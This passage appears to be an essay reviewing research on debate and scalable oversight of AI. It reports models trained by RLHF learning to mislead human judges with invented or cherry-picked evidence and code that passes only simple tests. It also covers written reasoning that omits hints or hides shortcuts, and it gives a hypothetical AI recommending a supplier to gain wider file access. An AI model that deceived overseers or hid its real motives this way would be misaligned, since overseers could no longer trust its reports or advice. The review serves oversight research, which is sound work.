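Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this obfuscated-arguments problem with an example from Beth Barnes's work in 2020. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes of similar size. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor.

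Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a number like this. If Bob picks a range at random, he has a nine in ten chance of challenging a true claim and losing. Alice may not know where the factor is either.

In this example, Bob could show the judge the quick test. An economic forecast may have no such test, and Bob may have only a well-founded belief that one of a thousand steps is wrong. The judge can't reject an argument whenever Bob says it has a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say that about a correct argument too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments with flaws that are hard to locate appeared in Barnes's experiments without anyone planning them.

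### Making the prover bet

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains an amount equal to his error if she is right about the direction and loses the same amount if she is wrong.

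In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that he has no idea which. That gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true, but it makes the argument as a whole certain to fail. Alice cannot tell the claims apart either. Suppose she picks one and bets that 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1. Once in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

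0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so she gets nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find. Under the old rules she would have won nine times out of ten.

The full protocol repeats this over several rounds, and a person judges only the last and smallest claim. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice can win back what she lost earlier to a dishonest Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can compete with a dishonest Alice without vastly more computing power than she has, if each claim splits into only a few parts. The computing power he needs includes a factor of 512 when each claim splits into three parts, and about a billion when it splits into ten.

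To be sure of winning, an honest Alice must also be able to answer every question her argument raises, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. The drug loses its majority only if at least two of those eight are wrong. The probability of that is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 1,000.

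Mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, but a proof checker can test them. Plans are a bigger problem. If a plan fails when any one of a hundred things goes wrong, Bob can defeat an honest argument for it by being slightly doubtful about everything. The protocol then rejects good advice, which is safer than accepting bad advice but could still do harm. Even when an argument is stable, Alice may gain only a small advantage from being honest. With ρ at 4 and claims split five times over, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4,096.

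An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now among its authors found the error and fixed it. The theorem assumes that people answer the last, smallest question correctly, and only experiments can show how often they do.

### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the debaters lacked that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. People wrote the arguments in some of these studies, and the AI debaters in the others were much weaker than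 today's.

Two newer experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge claims about the disease. Participants could question the AI systems over three rounds. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five versions of their experiment, on scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. Each person judged one case, and about half began with a false belief about the topic.

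| Percentage of correct judgments | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate helped in both experiments, and a single adviser didn't. That improvement is better established than the final accuracy of 57.6 percent, which is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The figures fit 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and with so few judges the true rate could easily be 50 percent.

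Groups did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussing the case afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Judges' confidence after a debate also helped predict their accuracy. Those who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, though they made up only about a quarter of the total.

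The experiment by Rahman and colleagues also offers some evidence that truth has an advantage. When the single adviser argued for the truth, 75 percent of the judges who had started out wrong switched to the correct answer, but when the adviser argued for a falsehood, 51 percent of those who had started out right still gave up the correct answer.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether rhetoric could cancel this advantage. The researchers had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to stick in the reader's mind. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30 percent of the judges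 could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to believe that side. The study used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. Accuracy over the whole experiment was close to chance. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons.

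In experiments with AI judges, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Nobody knows whether the same holds for people. In all the human experiments, the judges could understand the arguments well enough once they had read them, so none of these studies tested reasoning near the limit of what people can follow.

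### Learning to sound right

A machine can become more convincing without anyone intending it. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to produce answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after this training. The judges had three minutes for a question about a long passage, or ten minutes for a computer program.

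The training made people approve more answers, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41 percent of the wrong answers before the training and 65 percent afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 43 to 58 percent, which is worse than chance. The acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. The model had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the passage, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try but failed harder ones.

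These models were small by today's standards, and the judges had little time and no critic to help them. With a day for each answer, they would surely have caught more of the errors. But rewarding the model for approval was enough to mislead the judges, even without any intent to deceive. The same could happen with a superintelligence that learned to explain itself by seeing which explanations satisfied people.

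The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In nearly 19,000 conversations, AI systems and people tried to change others' minds, mostly about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

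Limiting the AI to a person's message length and writing speed did close the gap, making it only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Under these limits it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The effects also faded, from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, though this would do little to help someone who has to approve a plan the same afternoon.

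However, limiting what a machine may write can make its explanations worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes debates in which the critic learned to win by overwhelming an AI judge with words. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. An explanation of a superintelligence's reasoning might need far more than 150 words, which would leave readers vulnerable to the same tactic.

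### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how each one works. After trying to explain them, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for facts and for the plots of films, perhaps because people quickly find out when they can't recall a fact such as the name of a capital city, but seldom have to explain how something like a lock works.

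Anyone can take a zip apart to see how it works, but a reader of a machine's explanation may have only the feeling of having learned something to go on. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this feeling is a bad guide to accuracy. Inaccurate and accurate claims were equally strongly associated with people feeling that they had learned a lot. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

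Polished writing can make an explanation harder to judge. Tao warns that a proof can be "too slickly written", so that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, which show the reader where to slow down. Tao learned this from the papers of the mathematician Jean Bourgain. He once filled their margins with frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought by working through the difficult parts. An AI system could remove these signs and leave a text that is pleasant to read but teaches very little. Teachers will recognise a similar problem in students who follow every step of a lecture but cannot start the homework. Tao's warning comes from experience, and he has not measured the effect.

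Researchers can also train a model to write reasoning that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that fooled it. Only the small verifier judged solutions during training. Even so, as training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

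The helpful prover, which was trained to be legible, solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, so a developer who wants the most capable system has a reason to skip the legibility training. The problems were also school mathematics, which everyone involved could understand. The method adapts solutions to a weaker reader, but a superintelligence might have solutions that it could not adapt to any human reader without turning them into different, worse ones.

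### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written reasoning can leave out things that affected the answer. Researchers can test for this by slipping a hint into a question and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Models often leave the hint out, though far from always. Written reasoning tends to be more reliable when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down the steps, but models can do more and more without writing. Penalising what a model writes can also teach it to stop mentioning a shortcut but keep using it.

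A mathematical proof is just as good if the machine reached the result by a different route from the one the proof shows. Tao regrets that AI tools are so opaque about how they solved a problem, but mainly because false starts help other people learn.

Advice is different, because people use the stated reasons to work out when the advice will stop being good. Suppose a machine recommends a software supplier for its low price and quick delivery. Both claims are true, but the machine chose that supplier because the software would give the machine wider access to the company's files. Checking the price and delivery times would not reveal this motive. A second AI system might point out that other suppliers are just as cheap and quick, and a suspicious judge might then ask more questions. But a person could understand the stated explanation, find every part of it true, and still misunderstand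 why the machine gave the advice.

### An experiment that could separate the views

The existing experiments don't show whether people fail because they had only twenty minutes or because of the limits of human ability. A better experiment would start with several hundred completed trials of medicines, teaching methods or public programmes whose results are still sealed. It would include only kinds of trial whose results an AI system can predict much better than experts can. In half the cases, a second system trained to argue as convincingly as possible would argue for the wrong result.

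One group of people would judge the cases alone, and another would judge them after a debate. A third would spend months learning from the AI system, asking as many questions as they liked, and would then predict new trials without its help. The researchers would give the same lessons to a weaker AI model that started with no more knowledge of the subject than the third group but could process far more information at once. Schut and colleagues similarly tested AlphaZero's ideas on an earlier version of the program.

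If the people who only watched debates did as well as the students, that would support the view that checking is enough. If the students kept improving and gradually caught up with the machine, that would support Deutsch's view. The most interesting result for a pessimist would be a subject in which the weaker model learned from the lessons but the students did not, however long they studied. The lessons would then contain something teachable, and the difficulty would lie with the students. If neither learned anything, the more likely explanation would be that the machine's skill cannot be put into lessons or that the machine is a bad teacher.
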